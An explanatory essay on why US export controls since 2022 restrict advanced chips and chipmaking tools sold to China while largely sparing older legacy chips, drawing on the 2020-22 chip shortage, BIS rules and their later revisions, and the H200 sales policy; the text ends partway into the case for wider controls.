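# Why US export controls restrict advanced chips and largely spare older ones

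## Older chips, advanced chips and the shortage of 2020 to 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It has left most trade in older chips (also called legacy, mature-node or lagging-edge chips) alone. Older chips run cars, medical devices and power supplies, while advanced ones run data centres and the newest phones. People often attribute the restraint to the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which was worst in older chips. They reason that a government that had just seen car factories stop for lack of cheap parts would hardly want to make those parts scarcer. Whether that explanation holds depends on details, starting with what counts as an older chip.

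### What a node is

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, which are named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors (the switches that do the computing) into the same area of silicon.

Until the mid-1990s, the number in a chip generation's name matched two measurements, according to Moore's article *The Node Is Nonsense* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. These were the length of a transistor's gate, which switches the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Engineers typically shrank both by 30% per generation. This cut the area each transistor took up by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so each generation fitted about twice as many transistors into the same space.

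Node names then stopped matching the sizes of chip features. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's 22 nm chips of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and half the distance between their wires was 40 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran, told Moore that the number by then had "absolutely no meaning". TechSpot's *Aiming for Atoms* points out that within one manufacturer's range a smaller number still goes with real gains in density and efficiency, so Gargini's judgment is too harsh for most purposes. But a legal limit written in nanometres relies on labels that manufacturers choose themselves. Intel's 2011 chips also used transistors with a new shape, called FinFETs. In older, "planar" transistors the current runs through a flat channel, while in FinFETs the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it. Because the shape is a physical feature of the chip, it is a more reliable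 test than the node name, and US rules use both.

Transistor density determines how much calculation one chip can do. The 7 nm node reaches about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. It is four steps beyond 28 nm (28, 20, 14, 10, 7), which would mean sixteen times the density if each step still doubled it, but the true factor is different because node names no longer match physical dimensions. Smaller transistors also switch faster and use less energy each time. For a job that keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks, such as training a large AI model, the energy saving matters as much as the speed. Someone with only older chips can make up part of the difference by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and floor space.

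The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the current controls, cites these gains as the reason for concern. It describes faster operation and greater data storage and computational efficiency, and lists simulations of nuclear explosions and missiles among the uses.

### Why cars still use older chips

The chip that controls a car window does not need 100 million transistors per square millimetre. It is typically a microcontroller, a small self-contained computer that runs one function. It works alongside analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as a voltage or a temperature, and power chips, which must withstand voltages that would destroy a very small transistor. Shrinking these kinds of chips has little benefit and can make them work less well.

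Older chips make up 95% of the American car industry's chip consumption, according to *The Strategic Importance of Legacy Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Car chips must withstand heat, moisture, dust and vibration with almost no defects, and a long production record helps manufacturers achieve this. Cars also need far more chips than they used to: a typical vehicle had about 1,700 in 2021, twice as many as four years earlier. Medical device makers have a further reason to keep using older chips, because they sell the same product for years and replacing a chip can mean redesigning and retesting the device.

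Older chips range from specialised 28 nm microcontrollers to off-the-shelf 350 nm power components, according to *Thin Ice*, a study of China's chip capacity by the research firm Rhodium Group. Engineers call 28 nm the "forever node" because it is cheap and good enough for so many jobs. Advanced products need older chips too. In 2021 Apple had to cut its production plans for the iPhone 13 Pro Max, a phone with more than 2,000 components, because it was short not of processors but of power-management chips and other peripheral parts that cost a few cents each.

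### Two official lines and a gap

US regulators have drawn two lines, for different purposes, and the lines do not quite meet.

The cutoff for older chips comes from a subsidy programme. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip plants in the United States, on condition that for ten years they do not materially expand chipmaking in China or another "country of concern". Congress made exceptions for older, or "legacy", chips. *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a legacy logic chip as one of the 28 nm generation or older with planar transistors. The *Legacy semiconductor* entry in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still gives 28 nm.

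The line for advanced chips comes from the export rule of October 2022. It covers logic chips at 16/14 nm or smaller, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors whatever its number. (The double figure reflects branding, since different manufacturers sold much the same generation as "16" and "14".)

For memory chips, the two definitions neither overlap nor leave a gap. DRAM, a computer's working memory, is advanced at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less and legacy above that. NAND, the flash memory that stores files, is advanced at 128 layers or more and legacy below that. The only gap is in logic, where planar chips at 22 and 20 nm are neither legacy nor advanced. Intel's 22 nm FinFET chips count as advanced because their transistors have fins.

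The gap is narrow, but some chips in production fall within it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC runs 22 nm and 28 nm as one process family at its joint-venture plant in Kumamoto, Japan. If a plant in China made planar 22 nm logic, an American toolmaker could supply it without triggering the export rule's test for advanced fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers), though other controls might still apply. A company that had taken CHIPS Act money could not use the legacy exception to expand that plant. NIST also excluded some chips from the legacy category at any node, including radiation-hardened chips and chips for quantum computers, so even for the US government, age is only a rough guide to military importance.

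### How export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. An exporter must apply to BIS for a licence before shipping a controlled item. BIS announces in advance whether it will judge applications case by case or with a "presumption of denial", under which it nearly always refuses. Some controls depend on the item and others on its use. Since 2022 an exporter has needed a licence to send anything under BIS's jurisdiction, however ordinary, to a Chinese fab that the exporter knows is making advanced chips. The Entity List applies controls to named foreign organisations. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made outside the United States falls under US control if it comes directly from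 certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does. BIS can therefore control a sale from Taiwan to China in which no American company takes part. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to more of the world's chipmaking tools.

The Entity List restricts sales to an organisation but not purchases from it. Rhodium Group notes that American companies may keep buying from a listed Chinese chipmaker.

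### Four flows of trade

Measures called chip controls affect four different trade flows, and the risk to buyers outside China varies widely among them.

A ban on selling finished chips to China tends to ease supply elsewhere, because a company such as Nvidia can sell other customers the processors it may not sell to Chinese data centres. But factories in China also put foreign chips into goods for the rest of the world, and a ban without exceptions would stop those goods too. BIS anticipated this in 2022 and issued a temporary licence, valid until April 2023, for foreign companies that assembled, tested or distributed controlled items in China for customers elsewhere.

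**Foundry work for Chinese designers.** Many chip companies own no fab and have their designs made by a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worried that Chinese designers could get AI processors this way by disguising who they were or what the chip was for. It responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that BIS now presumes any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip, and that the foundry has three ways to show otherwise. BIS narrowed those ways in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

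When a foundry turns down orders, it has more capacity for other customers, so a general shortage outside China is unlikely here too. However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers based in Israel, among other countries, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. This disruption is limited to advanced chips.

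A ban on selling chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs works slowly. A fab that already has its machines can keep producing at least as long as it can get spare parts and service, so the ban first removes capacity that would have opened a few years later. That loss causes a shortage abroad only if foreign buyers would have needed the extra capacity and nobody else builds it instead. A ban on servicing would take effect sooner because it affects fabs that are already operating.

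Restricting the Chinese-made chips that the rest of the world buys could have an immediate effect. A foreign factory that depends on a Chinese part would lose it the day its own government banned the import or Beijing stopped the export. China made about 31% of the world's older chips at the end of 2023, by Rhodium Group's count. US export controls do not directly restrict these sales. Governments that want to restrict them use tariffs or purchasing bans, such as the US law that bars federal agencies from buying Chinese chips starting in 2027. Tariffs on bare chips miss most of the trade, because most Chinese chips that enter the United States arrive inside other components.

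The fear of another shortage of older chips is therefore relevant mainly to policy on selling tools to Chinese fabs and on the chips those fabs sell abroad. It gives hardly any reason to be lenient with AI processors, which the United States has tightly restricted.

### How the shortage arose

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, reports that chipmakers were already struggling to buy machines for making older chips before the pandemic. Diodes, capacitors and substrates (the bases on which chips sit) were also hard to get. Electric cars and 5G networks were increasing demand faster than supply grew. CSIS puts the growth of capacity for older chips at roughly 2% a year, compared with an average of 10% a year for the whole industry between 2010 and 2020.

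In 2020 carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. Meanwhile people stuck at home bought computers and other electronics, and worldwide demand for PCs rose by about 13%. Chip plants filled their capacity with that work. Car sales then recovered sooner than carmakers had expected, but the capacity was already taken. Carmakers could not catch up quickly because a typical automotive microcontroller takes six to nine months to make. Between the autumn of 2020 and the autumn of 2021, the price of common microcontrollers rose fivefold.

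Factory fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 closures then disrupted chip production. The Commerce Department treats these disruptions as a major cause of the shortage, one half of a "perfect storm". CSIS puts more of the blame on the surge in demand and on the car industry's habit of holding almost no stock. CSIS seems closer to the truth. Fires and closures happen in ordinary years without stopping car production on several continents, and they do not explain why carmakers suffered more than laptop makers, but the cancelled orders do. The disruptions did their damage because fabs had so little spare capacity: from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, fabs ran at more than 90% of capacity, which is very high for machinery that needs regular maintenance.

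### The Commerce Department's survey

Many claims about the shortage come from one survey. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip producers and buyers to volunteer information, and more than 150 responded, including nearly every major producer. Officials published the results on 25 January 2022.

Median demand for the chips that buyers singled out was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and supply did not rise to match. Median stocks fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 days' worth in 2021. Respondents said fab capacity was the main bottleneck and did not expect the shortage to ease within six months.

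The department also reported which chips were hardest to find:

| Type of chip | Nodes with large gaps between supply and demand |
|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nm |
| Analog chips | 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 nm |
| Optoelectronic chips (for sensors and switches) | 65, 110 and 180 nm |

These are only examples, but all are older chips by the 2023 definition, and none is close to 28 nm, let alone 16/14 nm.

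The drop in median inventory from 40 days to 5 applies to the products that respondents found hardest to get, and the median for all chips was presumably higher. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*, the statement from then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, leaves out that qualification and gives the figure as the median inventory of chips. It also gives the rise in demand as up to 20%. The department took the 90% figure for fabs from an industry association's annual report, not from the survey.

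The results were also useful to the department because it was pressing Congress for $52 billion in chip subsidies. Leopold (2022), in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, objected that the survey confirmed a disruption but did not by itself confirm the need for the money. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to later arguments about export controls. The survey is good evidence that older chips were scarce and stocks thin in 2021, but it contains nothing about China policy.

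### Why a short closure stops a factory

The fall in stocks mattered because a plant with less stock stops sooner when deliveries are interrupted. Suppose a car plant holds five days' supply of one microcontroller, and the only fab that makes it closes for two to three weeks. Chips already in transit delay the gap in deliveries but don't shorten it, so the plant still goes 14 to 21 days without new chips. It runs on its stock for five of those days and stops for the remaining 9 to 16. With the 40 days' stock of 2019, it would not have stopped.

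The plant cannot simply build cars without the part. Some carmakers sold cars without heated or adjustable seats, but they could not leave out an engine or brake controller, and any one of 1,700 chips can be the missing one.

After a fab reopens, it can take months to make up the lost output, because a busy fab has little spare capacity. A fab that normally runs at 90% of capacity loses the equivalent of 12.6 days of full production in a two-week closure (14 × 0.9). With only a tenth of its capacity to spare, it needs 126 days, about four months, to make up the loss. Making up for a three-week closure takes about six months. At 80%, which Rhodium Group gives as roughly the industry's ideal rate, the same fab would recover from a two-week closure in 56 days. These are best cases, because no fab runs at full capacity for months on end, and a fire or power cut can also ruin wafers partway through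 production.

### What it cost, and why so few firms build

Carmakers produced nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, and the U.S. Department of Commerce cited analysts who put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attributed a third of that year's US inflation to car prices, which she said had risen mainly because of the chip shortage. According to CSIS, carmakers in North America cut 4.3 million vehicles from their schedules between the start of 2021 and the middle of 2022. Medical device makers had to look for parts on the spot market, and some patients had trouble getting critical devices.

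The world market for car chips was worth $38.7 billion in 2020, according to an estimate that CSIS cites. The carmakers lost more than five times that much revenue in a single year. Losses that large might have justified a great deal of spare capacity, but the chipmakers would have had to build it, and the losses fell on the carmakers.

A new fab for older chips looks like a poor investment to a chipmaker. Machines are the main cost of a fab, and a company writes them off over several years. After that, the fab only has to cover its running costs, so it can sell chips cheaply and still make money. A new fab making the same chips has to compete with these older fabs while also earning back the price of its machines. CSIS reports that firms can reach the margins they need on these chips only with equipment they have already written off. Only about a sixth of the industry's investment was going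 into older chips.

Many older chips are made on 200 mm wafers, and new machines for that size are hard to find. A company can build a fab for 300 mm wafers instead, but each of those has 2.25 times the area, so the fab needs far more orders to stay full. The company also has to predict demand years ahead. When CSIS wrote, soon after the shortage, some kinds of chip were already in surplus, and a fab ordered in the panic of 2021 would have opened into that market. State-funded Chinese competitors add to the risk because they can put market share ahead of profit.

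Some companies build anyway, usually with a customer or a government sharing the risk. The Taiwanese foundry Vanguard and the Dutch chipmaker NXP opened a joint plant in Singapore in September 2026 for chips at 130 to 40 nm. Construction took 22 months, according to World Journal's *世界先進董座：8吋廠產能徹底爆掉 短缺將延續數年*. Mass production should start in early 2027 and reach full output of 44,000 wafers a month in 2029. Customers have already booked all of that output. In the United States, senators secured $2 billion of the CHIPS Act's $52 billion for older chips. The Commerce Department later spoke of about $10 billion for a broader category that included current-generation chips and suppliers.

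The supply of older chips still falls short of demand. In November 2026, Stefan Tilger, interim chief executive of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, said that investment in the technologies behind diodes, transistors and other basic parts had lagged for years. He added that demand from AI data centres was now drawing capacity away from these parts (Reuters, *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain*). Chip designers and others in the industry generally expect the current shortage to last longer than the one that followed the pandemic (Liu, 2026, *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028*).

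## The case for restricting only advanced chips

The officials who wrote the October 2022 controls worried above all about computing power. A country with enough of it can train powerful AI systems and simulate weapons in detail, and by 2022 that much computing power required advanced chips. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and friendly countries, could make those chips or the machines used to produce them, so a ban had a fair chance of working. Leaving the rest of the trade alone would let Western companies keep earning money in China and avoid disrupting factories around the world that depend on cheap, ordinary chips.

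### What the October 2022 rule restricts

BIS issued the rule on 7 October 2022. CSIS, in *A Seismic Shift*, called it the most expansive export control action in decades. The rule restricts sales of finished AI processors to China. It also restricts the machines, supplies and American expertise that Chinese fabs need, so that China cannot make its own processors instead.

The rule covers a processor if it is both fast and well connected. BIS measures speed by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip is fast enough to be covered if the result is at least 4,800, which it reaches with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. It must also be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, because chips that train a large AI model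 together have to keep sharing results. The test does not depend on the node, although in practice only advanced chips meet it. Exporters need a licence to sell such a chip, or a computer that contains one, to China, and BIS presumes that it will refuse.

BIS also restricted supplies for supercomputers. It defined these as systems capable of 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ high-precision calculations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet (about 6,400 square feet of floor space). Even fairly ordinary processors need a licence if the exporter knows they are going into such a machine.

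BIS named eleven kinds of chipmaking machine that need a licence for any customer in China. All eleven deposit very thin films, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, in the contacts, wires and gates of advanced chips. Many other tools can make both older and advanced chips, so whether they are restricted depends on what the customer produces. The restriction applies if a Chinese fab makes any advanced chips: logic at 16/14 nm or smaller or with non-planar transistors, DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or NAND with 128 layers or more.

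Exporters need a licence for everything they knowingly send to such a fab. An exporter who does not know what the fab makes still needs one for chipmaking tools, materials, software and technical know-how, because otherwise companies would have had a good reason not to ask. BIS refuses these applications by default too, but decides case by case for advanced fabs in China whose owners are American or come from a list of friendly countries.

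One provision also covers toolmaking for much older chips. Exporters need a licence to supply anything that a company in China will use to develop or build chipmaking tools, including lithography machines for features just under 2,500 nm wide. So BIS let Chinese fabs buy foreign machines for older chips, but tried to keep American parts away from Chinese companies that might learn to build such machines. The rule therefore restricts toolmaking more broadly than chipmaking, and leaves China's older fabs dependent on foreign suppliers.

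The last part of the rule covers people, since BIS can regulate an American engineer even when the foreign machine he services contains no American technology and may be outside its jurisdiction. BIS told "US persons", which includes companies as well as citizens and permanent residents, that they need a licence to ship, help to ship or service even such foreign items for a Chinese fab advanced enough to fall under the rule. The legal basis is a 2018 act of Congress that requires controls on Americans' involvement in nuclear weapons and missiles. Those controls had generally applied only when people knew they were helping such a programme. BIS argued that people can't easily know this in China, because its policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian and military industry. It therefore treated all support for advanced chipmaking in China as a possible contribution to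 weapons.

BIS expected the rule to bring about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and computers and only 75 for tools and other supplies to fabs and toolmakers. These numbers understate the rule's reach, because companies rarely apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

### The military reasons

BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other weapons, and to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also mentioned autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS quoted a 2021 intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

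The most concrete evidence concerns supercomputers. China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors and circuit boards to build two of them, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. US officials believed these machines were used for nuclear weapons work, and restricted exports to the university in 2015. In 2022 BIS tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations, including the university, seven national supercomputing centres and several AI companies.

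The TianHe case shows that the military risk is real, but it is a weaker argument for drawing the line where BIS did. US officials believed that by 2015 China was already running military simulations on the chips of the time. Withholding later chips can limit improvements to those simulations, but China can still run the ones it has. The argument from AI is stronger because AI's demand for computing keeps growing. A developer that cannot buy new chips falls further behind each time its competitors build a larger data centre.

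Officials and analysts have since described AI as the main reason for the controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (December 2024) calls the chip controls "the means" and AI "the end". Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rule, similarly says in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that national security officials worry about the AI that the chips make possible and its military uses.

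### As large a lead as possible

The United States had long tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, an approach that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called a "sliding scale". In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said this was no longer enough. For fundamental technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

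The difference between a fixed limit and a sliding scale grows with time. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as good as the last. Under a sliding scale of two generations, American chips are always four times as good as the ones China may buy. Under a fixed limit, they are four times as good after two generations, 16 times after four and 64 times after six. But a fixed limit works only if China cannot make the restricted chips itself, which is why BIS restricted chipmaking tools as well as processors.

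There is good evidence that the lack of chips has held back Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. CSIS quotes this along with a similar remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Clark may be biased because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Liang had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the ban, though he may have hoped to get it changed.

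However, a group of older chips can sometimes replace a newer one, which weakens controls that cover only advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) warns that advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together, may let companies get around the controls in this way.

### Small yard, high fence

Sullivan's second reason for a narrow policy, given in the September speech, was that about 80% of America's success in technology would depend on 20% of the technologies. Five days after the rule came out, in another speech also titled *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he used the phrase "small yard, high fence", which think tanks had been repeating for years. It means protecting only a few technologies but protecting them strictly. He described the new controls as "carefully tailored" and said that chokepoints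 for basic technologies had to be inside the yard.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that so few firms or countries control that they can effectively deny others access to it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an example. It supplies data fast enough that a powerful AI processor doesn't spend much of its time waiting. At the end of 2024, three companies dominated the world market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. If all three stop selling to a Chinese chip designer, it has almost nowhere else to buy HBM.

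At an event in February 2024, the historian Chris Miller of Tufts University said that very few companies can make the most advanced chips and tools, while many more can make older generations of tools, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Experts Discuss Challenges of Controlling Mature Chips*. That makes wider controls harder to enforce. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an American machine may find another supplier, perhaps in China, so the American company would lose the sale with little effect on the fab. Miller thought this had made policymakers hesitate to extend the controls.

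The number of suppliers matters even for advanced tools, because several of the most important toolmakers are Dutch or Japanese. In December 2024 Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that when she set the rules she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". Narrow controls help win allied support, because governments can accept limits on a few products with clear military uses more easily than limits on most of what their companies sell to China.

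So far the controls have limited China's output of advanced chips more than its knowledge of how to make them. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, before the rule existed and without any EUV machines. According to CSIS, Estevez had expected the controls to shut down advanced production at SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers, which did not happen. But SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, and at the end of 2024 it was processing tens of thousands at most. This shortfall is a serious limit for an AI industry that needs enormous numbers of chips.

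### Revenue and everyday goods

CSIS lists three main aims of the controls: denying China AI chips, keeping it from making its own, and protecting American companies' revenue. Chip companies fund research on the next generation of chips largely from sales of the current one. If they lost the whole Chinese market, they would have less to spend on the research needed to extend the US lead, as Sullivan wanted. Letting them sell less advanced products, which presumably pose less of a threat, preserves some of that revenue.

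The trade figures fit this intention fairly well. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct US exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell each year to $4.2 billion in 2024, a drop of 38%. The true loss was probably smaller, because these figures exclude sales through other countries, and American toolmakers greatly expanded their production abroad to keep supplying China.

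But the sales to China that supported American research also helped Chinese chipmakers become competitive. Revenue is also no reason to stop sales at 16/14 nm, since the most advanced products bring in the most money. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, has used a version of the revenue argument against the chip controls themselves. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, warned in 2023 that the controls could spur the growth of a rival technology industry. Revenue can therefore justify sparing older chips only if something else, such as military risk, justifies the ban on advanced ones.

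The officials also wanted to leave civilian supply alone. Sullivan said the controls addressed "straightforward national security concerns", which would be hard to defend as a description of a ban on the parts in household goods. Andreas Schumacher, an executive at the German chipmaker Infineon, made this distinction at the same event as Miller. Schumacher called controls on advanced technology for security reasons "very reasonable", but thought the discussion about chips in "the proverbial toaster or washing machine" was about economic security or simply free trade. Infineon has an interest in the answer because it makes many such chips, but the distinction is sensible. BIS was concerned enough about civilian trade to add temporary relief for supply chains even to its rule on advanced chips.

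### The updates of 2023 and 2024

The 2022 rule covered only processors that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia soon designed versions that fell outside it. The company kept the processing speed of its A100 and H100 chips, cut their data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its AI models.

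In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by judging processors on their total processing performance and their performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. It also extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought, so that they could not get the chips through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia responded with another set of chips for China, including the H20. The H20 had less processing power but very fast memory, which made it better suited to running AI models than to training them.

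| Date | US decision | Nvidia's main products for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | BIS restricts the A800 and H800 | H20, L20 and L2 |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 | H20 sales stop without a licence |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds for the US government | H20 |
| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 sales | H200, under licence |

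The December 2024 update dealt with memory and tools. BIS restricted sales of HBM to China for the first time, setting a limit of 3.3 gigabytes per second of data transfer for each square millimetre of a memory stack's area. HBM2, which came out in 2016, stays just below the limit, and Chinese customers may still buy it if they do not use it for AI. Because Samsung and SK Hynix make their memory with American tools, BIS could apply the foreign direct product rule to them as well as to Micron.

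BIS also wanted to make multi-patterning harder. This technique, in which a fab builds one fine layer from several exposures or processing steps, had allowed SMIC to make 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines. BIS restricted the better immersion DUV machines for all of China. It also added to a list of "node-agnostic" tools, which can make both older and advanced chips, but it mostly restricted these only for particular fabs and companies. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The node-agnostic controls covered some equipment that older fabs use, but BIS was still targeting advanced production. For example, it tried to let Chinese companies keep buying simpler versions of the machines that make vertical connections through a chip, because older chips need those connections too.

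To make the tool controls effective abroad, BIS claimed jurisdiction over some foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. By 2024 that could have covered nearly every chipmaking tool in the world. BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of these restrictions. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were not exempted, and BIS officials told CSIS they hoped this would encourage South Korea to adopt matching controls.

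The interest in revenue can work against the interest in denial, as it did when BIS left CXMT, China's strongest DRAM maker, off the Entity List. CXMT was mostly making older kinds of memory, and its capacity had reportedly grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which meant very large orders for foreign tools. CSIS concluded that the tool industry had found those orders too attractive to give up, and cited an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued against restricting CXMT. But CXMT was also planning to make HBM2, which BIS had just restricted, and the machines and experience it gained from older memory could help it do so.

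### Sales of the H200

Since January 2026, China has no longer been completely shut out of advanced chips either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for processors up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The chips must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit of 4,800 on essentially the same scale. BIS still presumes denial for chips above these limits, and for H200-class chips that ship to China from outside the United States or go to Chinese companies abroad.

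Applicants may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must first test samples of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen the people who use them remotely. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity needed to make equally advanced chips for American users. BIS thus wrote protection against shortages into its licensing policy for AI processors, but not for the chips used in cars.

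President Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would make the change in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Estevez disagreed, saying in the Covington article that the chips would help China narrow the gap in AI because computing power was one of its main constraints.

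This policy is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, so the United States has come close to restoring the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. Kessler also applies the argument for selling older products to much more advanced chips than the 2022 rule did. The change shows that the limit depends on who is in office, but it does not refute the 2022 rule's rationale about the military value of AI chips.

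The effect on Chinese computing has been limited so far, partly because Beijing has restricted imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters reports that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing wanted to encourage the use of domestic processors, and about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

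Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November, a day after BIS issued a new rule on remote access to AI chips, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. American officials do not seem to have been the obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster.

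### Weapons that run on older chips

Most weapons run on older chips. Missile guidance systems and radios do not need AI data-centre processors, and equipment that stays in service for decades often contains parts that were already old when it was built. If the aim is to hold back China's armed forces, a policy that spares older chips seems to miss most of the chips they use. BIS claimed only that advanced chips have "more significant" military, intelligence and security applications.

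The officials' best reply is that nobody can deny China older chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies imposed what Sullivan's September speech called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy. Sullivan said these forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. Sullivan meant this as proof that export controls hurt, and no doubt they did, but it also means that a country under near-total restrictions could still get chips for its weapons from kitchen appliances. China would not need to do that, since it is a large producer of older chips itself.

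Weapons also require far fewer chips than AI. An army can arm a large number of missiles with a few thousand smuggled chips, while by 2024 a leading AI data centre could contain 100,000 processors. Reporters had by then found at least eight networks smuggling Nvidia chips to China, each with deals worth more than $100 million. At $25,000 a chip, $100 million buys 4,000 chips, which would be plenty for a weapons programme but only 4% of the number in such a data centre. A ban on advanced chips can therefore restrict AI even if some are smuggled, whereas a ban on older chips would have to be almost perfect to keep them out of weapons.

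The United States does control some sales of ordinary technology to military buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, there is a separate list of military end users, and suppliers need licences to sell them certain goods that have both civilian and military uses. Such controls can raise costs and cause delays, as they did in Russia, without cutting off other buyers.

This reply works well for the chips themselves, which can be taken out of appliances such as dishwashers, but less well for the machines that make them. Very few companies in the world make the immersion DUV lithography machines that many 28 nm chips require.

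## The case for extending controls to older chips and the machines that make them

Some people who want wider controls fear that Chinese companies will take over the market for older chips and leave everyone else dependent on them. Others are worried about AI, and would have little objection to Chinese fabs making car chips if the machines that print those chips could not also print AI processors. Politicians often make both arguments at once because both lead to limits on the same machines. But each argument justifies a different limit, and evidence against one may not weaken the other.

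### Fear of Chinese dominance

Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said in November 2023 that the United States was very late in controlling older chips and should require licences for them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Is Late to Export Controls for Legacy Chips*. She argued that 28 nm chips "are the ones that matter" because shrinking transistors further brings very little gain. That is a fair description of chips for household appliances such as washing machines, but it is wrong about AI chips, because the gains below 28 nm are the reason for the existing controls.

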